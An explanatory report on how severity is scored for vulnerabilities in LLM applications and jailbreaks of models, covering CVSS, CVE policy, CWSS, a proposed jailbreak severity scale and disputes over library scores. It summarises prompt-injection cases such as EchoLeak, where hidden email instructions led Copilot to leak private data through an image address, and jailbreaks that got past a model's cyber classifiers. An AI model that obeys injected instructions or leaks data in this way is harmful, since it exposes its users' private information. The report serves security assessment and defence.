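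Nagaraja and Bahsi's stronger criticism is that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly describe some behaviour of LLM services, such as an agent caught in an endless loop or a flood of prompts that drives up costs. Analysts have to approximate these with the ordinary access metrics, so distinct attacks get similar values. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this as a limitation of their method and did not measure how much ranking information it loses. They expect version 4.0 to do better but have not yet tested it.

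The scores differed once the researchers added defences. Making every entry route for prompt injection harder to use cut the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62, which lowers the base score from 7.5 to 5.3. Guardrails on the prompts alone cut exploitability to 2.22, for a base score of 5.9. These reductions come from assumptions about how each defence changes the metrics, not from tests against real attackers. They suggest that CVSS scores can distinguish between LLM applications when the scorer knows how each one is built, but someone scoring a base model doesn't have that information.

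### Records for products instead of models

Vendors avoid most of these problems by scoring the product. In February 2025 GitLab published CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the paid edition of its software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. GitLab scored the flaw at 6.4 and released fixed versions that administrators can install. The CVE record has no score for the language model behind the feature.

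CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might later retrieve while answering a question. Copilot could then put private data into the address of an image, and the user's browser would send it out when loading the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected.

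Microsoft and the NVD agreed that a stranger could easily attack over a network without help from a user. They disagreed about the rest:

| Scorer | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Changed | High | Low | None | 9.3 |
| NVD | Unchanged | High | None | None | 7.5 |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the difference and integrity for the other 0.7. Microsoft's vector is the same as the one for the hypothetical mail assistant with changed scope. The scorers disagreed about where the vulnerable system ended, even though they were scoring a single, known product. Both scorers chose None for user interaction, although the user had to ask Copilot something before the attack could work. Counting that question as required interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2.

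Even so, the scorers disagree less than they would about a base model. Both knew what Copilot could read and how the data could leak, and neither had to imagine an agent that runs code.

### Whether a model can have a CVE record

The CVE Program has not excluded models. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) report that participants in a workshop that year tried the proposed rules on examples of AI flaws and saw no reason to refuse CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in large language models. A working group then set out to clarify the policy. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for January 2025 show that it was still drafting a document, and by October it had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for October 2025 record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Program does not seem to have published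 a final version of the playbook.

For now, flaws in models fall under the general CVE rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNAs may not base the decision to issue a CVE number solely on whether the product uses AI. A downloadable model is arguably a product, so a flaw in one can qualify, but only if attackers can exploit it to cause one of these harms.

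Three other rules affect prompt injection. CNAs should not normally treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, which probably excludes many individual jailbreaks and injections that only get past a filter or a model's training. But CNAs should issue CVE numbers whether or not a fix exists. If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should issue the number.

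The rule for products that depend on other products is probably the most important. If there is a secure way to use the underlying product, each vulnerable application needs its own CVE record; if not, one record covers them all. Developers seem able to use a model fairly safely, for example in a summariser without tools, which favours separate records such as those for GitLab and Copilot. Someone who believes that no model is safe with untrusted text could argue for one record. The rules favour separate records when a CNA is uncertain, so current practice fits them well.

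NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that practice more firmly. It argues that a CVE should help users find and fix a specific weakness, and that a CVE for a model's openness to adversarial prompts would only repeat what is true of all models. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passes on the query, not with the database. It makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and remove the specific corrupted file.

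NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it publishes models, but it also publishes frameworks, which would get the CVEs under its proposal. The argument about usefulness is persuasive. The comparison with SQL injection is less so, because language models, unlike databases, give developers no reliable way to keep commands separate from data. An application developer can limit the damage from a prompt injection but cannot fix the cause. NVIDIA also says CVEs are for "fixable weaknesses", but the CVE Program's rules do not require a weakness to be fixable.

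Leaving models out of the CVE system also has drawbacks. Zafran, which sells vulnerability management software, argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that without shared identifiers, researchers describe the same AI problem in different ways and defenders take longer to respond. An identifier could help with this even without a CVSS score. The CWE entry for prompt injection already provides a common name for the weakness, but not for its occurrence in a particular model.

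### Scoring a type of weakness

MITRE has also tried scoring weaknesses apart from any one product. Its Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS), last revised in 2014, can rate a single finding in a program's code. It can also rate a whole type of weakness, to help an organisation decide which types to tackle first. CVSS, by contrast, generally assumes that someone has already found and confirmed a specific flaw.

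CWSS starts with a score from 0 to 100 for the weakness itself, based on factors such as its technical impact and how well built-in controls work. It multiplies this score by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first reflects how easily attackers can reach the weakness, and the second reflects its environment, based on factors such as the likely harm to the business and the chance of an attack. Scorers can mark a factor as unknown instead of guessing.

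Some of these factors suit a base model better than anything in CVSS. Training that makes a model resist most injections could count as a partly effective control, so a more resistant model would score lower. CWSS also rates how widely the weakness occurs across deployments, from "all" to "rare", but moving from one extreme to the other changes the final score by at most 10 points.

The impact still depends on the application. MITRE addressed this with a companion framework in which organisations describe typical settings, called vignettes, and state how much each kind of technical damage would matter there. The summariser, the mail assistant and the coding agent could each be a vignette, and prompt injection would have a different score in each. People could then at least compare models in the same setting.

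CWSS has always been used far less than CVSS, and MITRE designed it before anyone built products on large language models. Someone would have to write vignettes for LLM applications and persuade model developers to use the same ones. Scoring prompt injection as a type would also do little to help people choose between two models unless the developers measured how often each model obeys injected instructions.

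## Severity scales that rate a jailbreak apart from any application

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against harmful requests. The attacker is usually the model's own user, who wants help with something the developer has blocked. That user wants the answer itself, so the model does not need access to a mailbox or a server. A scorer may therefore be able to rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, without guessing how the model is deployed. In 2026, AI developers began to build a severity scale on this idea for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

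### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The scale came out of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those in the United States. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

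There was no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic said it was working on a common rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). A few days later it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a tool for companies and governments to discuss the risks of a jailbreak. CVSS mainly helps customers decide what to repair first, but they cannot repair the safeguards of a model they rent over the internet.

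### Four axes

Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what an attacker gains, and two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in practice.

| Axis | What the scorer judges | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if the model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
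| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | The attacker does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

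Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be with language models. A technique that produces expert-level attack code but that only a skilled prompter can use rates high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The ratings are reversed for a trick that anyone can copy but that yields only what beginners' tutorials contain.

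The quality of the answers also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities in a program and only two are real, an expert can check the list but a beginner cannot, so the model has not replaced the expert. Anthropic lowers the rating in such cases. This lets scorers partly record unreliability, which CVSS does not, though it covers useless answers more clearly than jailbreak attempts the model refuses.

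Getting past a safeguard does not count as a gain by itself. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests too, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may therefore only unlock help with a routine security check. If scorers rated every bypass as a failure, a developer who widened the margin would appear to have more severe jailbreaks.

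### From four ratings to a level

The scorer adds up the four ratings and converts the total to one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). With G for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability, the procedure is:

```
If G = 0:    level = CJS-0, and scoring stops
Otherwise:   initial level = level for (G + B + W + D)
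             final level   ≥ initial level
```

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A Critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a Low one if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five.

Adding the axis scores makes sense if each extra point on an axis multiplies the expected harm by roughly the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. This is an interpretation, since Anthropic says only that the scale is logarithmic "in spirit", but it explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability does no extra harm, however well known or easy to use it is, yet without the rule it would still score points on the other three axes. The CVSS formula has a similar exception for flaws with no impact.

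Above zero, a low score on one axis can be offset by higher scores on the others. A technique with a capability gain of 1 reaches the same total as one with a gain of 4 if it scores three more points across the other axes. A public technique that helps attackers slightly could therefore get the same severity level as a secret one that gets the model to do an expert's work.

The calculated level is a floor. Scorers may raise it if they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

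- The model has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick remedy, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a much greater risk.

CVSS treats the second of these differently, since the lack of a patch does not affect a base score.

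### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021 and let strangers run code on a very large number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding this flaw, and scores the jailbreak at different times.

Two of its three versions are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find the flaw at that time. In the third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the flaw, although it is now famous and every scanner detects it.

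| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Severity of the jailbreak | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |
| CVSS 3.1 base score of Log4Shell itself | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last row, which is not part of Anthropic's example, concerns a different question. Log4Shell's own score has stayed at 10.0 because the flaw is just as dangerous to a server that still runs the old library. But the jailbreak has become harmless, because attackers no longer need a model to find the flaw.

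The example also shows why raters need to be able to use judgement to raise the level. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth, which would have lowered the total. Yet in 2021 a single discovery of that kind was enough to endanger much of the internet. Such a case fits Anthropic's first reason for raising a level almost exactly.

Scorers could easily apply the example too literally. A responsible researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak on an old, well-known flaw to avoid creating a new danger. The demonstration gives attackers no new abilities, but the technique might work equally well on flaws that nobody has found. The zero in Anthropic's example is right for a jailbreak that yields only Log4Shell. To score a broader technique, the scorer would need to test the jailbroken model on vulnerabilities that public tools miss.

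### How the scale differs from a CVSS base score

| | CVSS base score | CJS level |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in a product | A technique for getting past a model's safeguards |
| What the scorer must assume | How people deploy the product | What attackers can already do |
| Change over time | Meant to stay constant | Changes as public tools improve and techniques leak |
| Adjustment for one deployment | Users can raise or lower the score with environmental metrics | None |
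| Adjustment by judgement | None in the formula | Upward only |
| Result | 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1 | Five levels |

Two of the axes tend to move in opposite directions. A jailbreak's capability gain shrinks as scanners and competing models improve, while its discoverability can grow as more people learn the technique. A jailbreak might therefore become more severe in the weeks after someone publishes it, then less severe over the following year.

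The floor does not prevent this decline, because it limits only what scorers may do with the result of one calculation. A new calculation against better public tools can give a lower level, as it does for Log4Shell, so a CJS level is hard to interpret without the date it was calculated.

The two systems also differ in how they treat secrecy. A CVSS base score stays the same however few people know about the flaw, but Anthropic gives a discoverability rating of 0 to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. That rating is a reasonable estimate of the immediate danger, but not a worst-case assumption, since reporters can change their minds and attackers can find the same technique independently.

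### What the worst case now depends on

A scorer rating a flaw in a shared library imagines the most dangerous program that could reasonably contain the library, whereas an attacker with a jailbreak can choose where to use the model. If one company's chatbot has an extra filter, the attacker can go to another company's chatbot or straight to the model's developer. The protection in a single application therefore does little to reduce the overall risk, so it makes sense that the CJS scale has no equivalent of the environmental metrics. This reasoning is weaker when the most capable version of a model is open only to approved customers, because the attacker cannot choose that version.

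The uncertain assumption is now what the attacker starts with. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with publicly available resources such as scanners and attack tools. An intelligence agency with its own unpublished tools would gain less than the scale indicates. A beginner who has never managed to use the public tools could gain more, but Anthropic looks for gains that would help experts "and not only novices". The approach therefore assumes a fairly competent attacker with access to public resources, which is not a pure worst case.

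Stating the assumptions behind a jailbreak's severity level would help as much as it does in a CVSS advisory. The statement could read, "Scored on 1 July 2026 against public scanners and the models then generally available, for an attacker with professional experience." Someone reading the level a year later would at least know which comparison to repeat.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of advanced AI, had already called the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and suggested that companies might benefit from common practices. The CJS scale is a step towards a common practice, but Anthropic's phrase "comparable publicly deployed resources" still leaves much open to interpretation.

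### Why the scale does not suit prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker uses someone else's model against them. The mail assistant flaw that scored 8.2 or 9.3 under CVSS would probably score zero for capability gain on the CJS scale, so scoring would stop at CJS-0, because the attacker learns nothing about hacking and the model does nothing that requires expertise.

The attack would rate low even if it were harmful, because the scale has no axis for what a model can access. It may not bypass the kind of safeguard Anthropic has in mind, since forwarding mail is part of the assistant's job and the only problem is that the instruction comes from the wrong person.

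CVSS is hard to apply to misuse because its impact metrics measure harm to systems. A jailbroken model keeps working normally, and its user gets what they wanted. Any victims are other people whose systems the user may later attack. A scorer could count those systems as subsequent systems in CVSS 4.0, but would have to guess what the user does next.

The same difference appears with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes its own, and it does not consider a technique that makes Claude reveal a system prompt to be a cybersecurity risk. But if a company has put confidential information in its application's system prompt, the same technique could cause a loss of confidentiality, which CVSS can record.

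Some attacks need to be scored under both systems. Suppose an injected web page makes a coding agent break into other machines on its owner's network, which the model's safeguards should have blocked. The CJS level would reflect the hacking ability the attacker got from the model, while a CVSS score for the agent would reflect the access its owner had given it. No published method combines the two.

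### 0DIN's score

0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI models, already ranks jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

```
Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)
```

BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the technique affects, RT measures how easily it transfers to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the resulting answers are. If each runs from 0 to 1, BV and BM together make up 40 per cent of the score.

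The CJS scale and 0DIN's can therefore rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. A technique that works on every model and every subject but produces harmless answers would score 7.0 with 0DIN and CJS-0 with Anthropic. A technique that works on only one model but gets dangerous answers on any subject would score little more than 6 with 0DIN, but Anthropic might rate it Critical if that model were much better at hacking than anything else available.

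The first case is partly theoretical, because 0DIN also tests the answers and accepts a submission only if they score at least 70 per cent. Still, the weights suit an organisation looking for techniques that affect the whole industry, and are less useful to a government worried about one exceptionally capable model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks of new AI models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

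The proposal matters partly because of the Forum's members. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them were already working on the rubric that Anthropic announced that month, so the Forum's involvement mainly adds Meta and OpenAI. Developers outside the Forum, including the Chinese companies that release many of the most capable downloadable models, have no obvious reason to adopt its scale.

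A jailbreak scale would also fill a gap in the existing safety policies of the Frontier Model Forum's members. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each member has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under these policies, a developer adds safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak partly undoes those safeguards. The developer could use a severity level to judge how much protection is lost, and so whether the safeguards still do what the policy requires.

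### Criticisms

#### Who assigns the level

Researchers who report jailbreaks disagree with developers about severity. FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers still contest the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee to act on any particular report. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer specific ways to report jailbreaks.

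A common scale would narrow such disputes, because the two sides would have to say which axis they disagree about, but it would not settle them. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but it reviews the submissions itself. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a commercial interest in rating them low, as the Fable 5 suspension showed.

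The floor is a partial answer. It prevents a developer from calculating a High level and then lowering it to Medium, but the developer can still choose lower ratings on the axes. Capability gain is the most influential axis and the hardest to check from outside. Software vendors have a similar conflict of interest when they score their own flaws, but anyone can publish a competing CVSS vector. Publishing the four ratings with each CJS level would let outsiders propose competing ratings too.

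#### Severity and likelihood in one number

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS, the SSVC decision tree and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

The CJS scale combines some factors that those systems keep separate, such as capability gain, which mostly concerns severity, and discoverability, which mostly concerns likelihood. Two jailbreaks with the same total may therefore need different responses. A mild jailbreak that is already public needs a quick fix, while a secret one that enables expert-level attacks needs a careful repair before anyone else finds it. A single level suits the officials Anthropic wants to reach, who may need to decide within days whether to restrict a model, but they would also need to know which of these two cases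 they were facing.

#### Several weak models

Measuring capability gain against other available tools can also hide a shared problem. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and attackers can jailbreak both. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can report zero capability gain, even though attackers have an ability they would lose if both companies fixed their models.

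FAR.AI's work suggests this is a practical concern. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as the weakest model, because attackers can choose the model whose safeguards are cheapest to beat.

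Anthropic has a good reason for including other models in its baseline. If many of them can find a vulnerability, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts the defenders who would have fixed it. That argument is convincing for abilities that other developers offer openly, but much weaker for abilities that another developer is trying to block. A sensible rule might count downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies, but leave out hosted models that attackers can misuse only through a jailbreak the developer could still fix.

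#### Rewards for silence and for publication

The discoverability axis creates awkward incentives. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately keeps its level down, which may give the developer less reason to hurry. If the developer does nothing, the researcher can raise the level by publishing the technique, though this also gives it to attackers. A developer could avoid this by basing its repair deadline on the level the jailbreak would have if it became public. That would bring the scale closer to CVSS, where a flaw has the same severity whether it is reported privately or publicly.

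#### Untested consistency

There seems to be no published test of whether independent scorers would give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. CVSS scorers often disagree even about whether an attack needs a network connection, which is a simpler question than how far a model's answer would advance a professional attacker. FAR.AI's cost measurements could make part of the judgement more objective, since the money an attacker must spend is easier to compare between laboratories than a rating for effort. They do not measure what the attacker gains once the jailbreak works, so the rating of that gain, which can end the scoring at zero, would still depend on expert opinion.

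## What one shared base score gives and what it costs

A flaw in a library has the same CVSS base score for everyone who uses the library, and FIRST tells scorers to base it on the most dangerous use they can reasonably expect. Many users are probably at less risk than the score indicates. How much that matters depends on whether they adjust the score for their own use or act on it unchanged.

### The case for one worst-case score

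The publisher of a shared component does not know how customers deploy it, so FIRST expects one base score generic enough to cover the worst cases across all customers, and leaves each customer to adjust it.

A shared score also gives people a common starting point. If a supplier and a customer disagree about a flaw, they can compare their vectors to see which answer they differ on.

The two possible errors also have different consequences. A user who sees a score that is too high can check the application and lower it, but a user who sees a score that is too low may never check. Suppose 1,000 companies use LangChain's faulty template code and 20 of them accept templates from customers. A score of 0 would be right for 980 companies and would leave 20 open to attack. If the companies act on the number alone, the high score is the better choice when:

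```
f × L > (1 − f) × c
```

Here *f* is the share of companies at risk, *L* is what a company at risk can expect to lose if it delays the repair, and *c* is the cost of an urgent repair that a company did not need. With 20 companies in 1,000 at risk, the high score is better if *L* is more than 49 times *c*. A stolen administrator's key could easily cost 49 times as much as a day of patching. If only one company in 10,000 were at risk, *L* would have to be more than 9,999 times *c*. The word "reasonable" in FIRST's rule should exclude such rare cases.

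Some evidence suggests that base scores help people find the flaws that matter. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares four scoring systems on 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates, and finds that flaws attackers later exploited tended to have higher CVSS scores. But this result may not apply to LLM frameworks, because Microsoft knows much more about how customers use its products than a library's maintainers know about the programs that contain it.

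### Users who stop at the base score

FIRST's argument depends on customers adjusting the score, and many do not. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Only 55 per cent used the temporal or environmental scores at work, although 70 per cent wanted to adapt base scores with at least one of them. The share who use these scores is probably lower among customers who only read scores.

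Security scanners make it easy to rely on the base score alone. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool and library for internet transfers, describes the problem in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025). A typical scanner identifies which version of a product is installed, looks up its CVE records and raises an alarm if a score exceeds a threshold. Stenberg says people have deleted parts of their operating system to silence these alarms.

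The total work can be large even if each repair takes little work. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg estimates that about thirty billion installations contain curl's library, so every CVE record creates work for security teams all over the world. The curl project does almost none of that work. In June 2026 it published 18 vulnerabilities with a single release, its highest number yet.

High scores also become less useful as they become more common. For *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) collected more than 31,000 CVE records. About 84 per cent of the vectors had an attack complexity of Low, and about 73 per cent had an attack vector of Network. These records cover all kinds of software, and many of the ratings are no doubt correct. But the worst-case rule pushes flaws in libraries towards the same two ratings, and a security team with forty flaws at 9.8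 cannot tell from the scores which to fix first.

### curl's refusal to publish scores

The curl project is a CNA, so it issues its own CVE records, but it does not give them CVSS scores. Its security team rates each flaw Low, Medium, High or Critical instead. Stenberg argues that CVSS works only if the scorer knows how people use the product, and that nobody can know this for code with so many uses. CVSS also has no metric for a flaw that affects only an unusual platform or few users. The Go programming language's security team follows a similar practice, and the Linux kernel's developers do not publish a severity level at all.

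The curl project left out the score, but its flaws still got one. In late 2024 CISA gave a 9.1 to CVE-2024-11053, which curl had rated Low because an attack required special circumstances. News sites then reported a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to bring the score at least down to 5.3, a value he could get the CVSS calculator to produce. Within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4, without explanation.

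A maintainer who declines to choose a worst case therefore leaves the choice to someone who knows less about the code. Much the same happened to LangChain's LLMMathChain flaw, which had no score until CISA added its 9.8. To keep others from choosing, the curl team considered attaching a fixed score to each of its four severity levels. The team decided against this because it would have had to invent a vector to match each number, which Stenberg considers close to lying. His objection to invented vectors is fair, but it is weaker against an ordinary base score with a stated assumption, because that score describes one possible deployment rather than every user's.

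Stenberg's account of the four levels is not quite consistent. In 2025 he wrote that the team can rate flaws better than a calculator because it knows how people use curl, but in the 2026 post he says the team does not know this and rates each flaw "from a pure curl point of view". A reader of the 2025 post asked why the team trusted its guesses about users it could not see.

The 2026 dispute shows that a maintainer cannot avoid such guesses. A researcher found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a host name that begins with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attack would need an unusual local setup. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE record because it considered an attack too unlikely. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which agreed with curl in June 2026. To make its decision, the team had to judge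 which setups people might plausibly have, as FIRST asks CVSS scorers to do.

Stenberg would prefer every user or distributor to set a score for its own use. He doubts that CVSS 4.0 or any later version can help, because one number cannot describe every environment. A member of the group that maintains CVSS replied that the group was discussing how library maintainers could publish separate scores for different platforms. That would help with a flaw that is serious only on Windows, for example, but not with the LangChain template flaw.

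### Who supplies a missing score

Until 2024 the NVD normally filled in the score when a CNA gave none. According to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*, CISA took over most of this work after the NVD fell far behind. CISA adds scores and other data through a project called Vulnrichment, which had covered 1,300 records by the time SecurityWeek reported its launch. CISA was still scoring curl's flaws in January 2026, when it gave CVE-2025-13034 a 5.9, according to GCVE's copy of the record.

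Since April 2026, NIST has added data only to NVD records for three groups of flaws: those that attackers are known to exploit, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software. It usually adds data for the first group within one business day of a flaw's entry in CISA's catalogue. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), a library counts as critical only if it is part of a product in a listed category, such as network monitoring or remote access tools, and the product needs it to work. Many LLM frameworks probably fall outside all three groups.

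If a CNA gives no score for a flaw outside these groups, NIST will not automatically add one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NIST will analyse such a flaw on request, but only if it has the resources. CISA may still supply a score, which the NVD can display next to its own data, so a score on the NVD's website is not necessarily NIST's judgement. If nobody scores the flaw, a scanner that looks only for high scores may miss it.

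### Rules that depend on the number

The payment card industry's threshold of 4.0 is the clearest example of a rule based on the score. A travel site that takes card payments could fail its security check because of the LangChain template flaw, although the flaw does not affect it. The successive scores for curl's CVE-2024-11053 show how much can depend on one scorer's opinion:

| Source of the rating | Rating | Result against a threshold of 4.0 |
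|---|---|---|
| curl | Low, without a number | No score to compare |
| CISA, at first | 9.1 | Fail |
| Stenberg's suggestion to CISA | 5.3 | Fail |
| CISA, after the correction | 3.4 | Pass |

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) lists the card industry's standard and US executive orders among the rules that rely on NVD data. Because NIST now leaves most scoring to others, a merchant's result under the card standard may depend on assumptions that a library's maintainers made without considering merchants.

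Repair deadlines can also depend on the score. Stenberg has heard of contracts that require a supplier to deal with scanner alerts within a fixed number of business days. Such a supplier may find it easier to install an unnecessary update than to convince a customer that the flaw does not affect the product. Not every deadline depends on the score. CISA set a three-day limit for the Ray browser flaw because of confirmed attacks.

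Severity can also determine what a researcher earns. The curl project paid for reports according to its four severity levels until Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026. Where such payments continue, researchers have a reason to argue for a higher rating. Zhang and colleagues found that platforms running reward programmes disagreed with the NVD especially often about integrity and availability. They suggest that rewards may encourage researchers to emphasise the damage, but their data included only four such platforms.

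### How consistently people score

A shared score is less useful as a reference point if it depends on who produced it. In the winter of 2020/21, Wunder and colleagues tested whether CVSS version 3.1 scores vary between evaluators. Each of the 196 participants filled in the base metrics for four flaws, from a set of eight, using written descriptions. The researchers compared some of the answers with FIRST's published guidance.

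| Flaw and metric | Answer under FIRST's guidance | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious file opened in the browser: attack vector | Network | About 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF: attack vector | Local | About 60% |
| Web page that runs an attacker's code after the victim follows a malicious link: user interaction | Required | 76% |
| Web page in which the attacker has stored the code: user interaction | Required | 58% |
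| The same two web page flaws: scope | Changed | About 40% |

For every flaw, about 60 per cent of participants chose Unchanged for Scope, whether or not that was correct. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses".

Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two flaws they had rated before, and 68 per cent of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. Of those, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

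More years of experience with CVSS did not lead to better answers. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of all participants had never read them. The typical assessment at work took five minutes, which leaves little time to consider how unknown users might deploy a library.

Scorers of shared components may well agree even less. Wunder and colleagues concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope partly because these seemed to depend least on context. Participants complained about missing context 67 times for the impact metrics, but only 8 times for the attack vector. For a library, even the attack vector depends on the program that uses it, which the scorer does not know. The same research group ran a survey on version 4.0 in 2024 (FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4*), but does not seem to have published the results.

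Published scores also disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared 44,180 flaws that both a CNA and the NVD had scored up to January 2025. For 194 of the 266 CNAs, the two scores for the median flaw differed on at least one metric. Agreement seems to have improved since then. On a broader measure, which counts a flaw as an agreement if only the CNA scored it, the share of CNAs whose scores typically differed on at least one metric fell from 48 to 16 per cent. Some of that fall may therefore have come from the NVD's backlog of unscored flaws, although Zhang and colleagues also found that descriptions had become longer.

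Some of these differences are correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a Linux distributor that scores a flaw lower than the original maintainers do because it turns on an extra security feature by default. Legitimate differences can be hard to tell from mistakes, as with a flaw in runC, a tool that starts isolated programs called containers. The NVD and the distributor Canonical rated the attack complexity Low, for a score of 8.6. Red Hat and SUSE rated it High, for scores of 7.7 and 7.5. Two analysts who had built a working attack agreed with the NVD about complexity but found that the attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. None of the four published vectors includes that condition. Adding it would lower the NVD's score to 7.7.

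### What language models can infer from a description

Language models might apply the rules more uniformly than people do. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models the descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records, leaving out the CVE numbers so that the models could not use them to look up or recall the official vectors. Each model chose answers for all eight base metrics. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

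| Metric | Baseline | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 79.0% | 89.4% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 75.2% | 89.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
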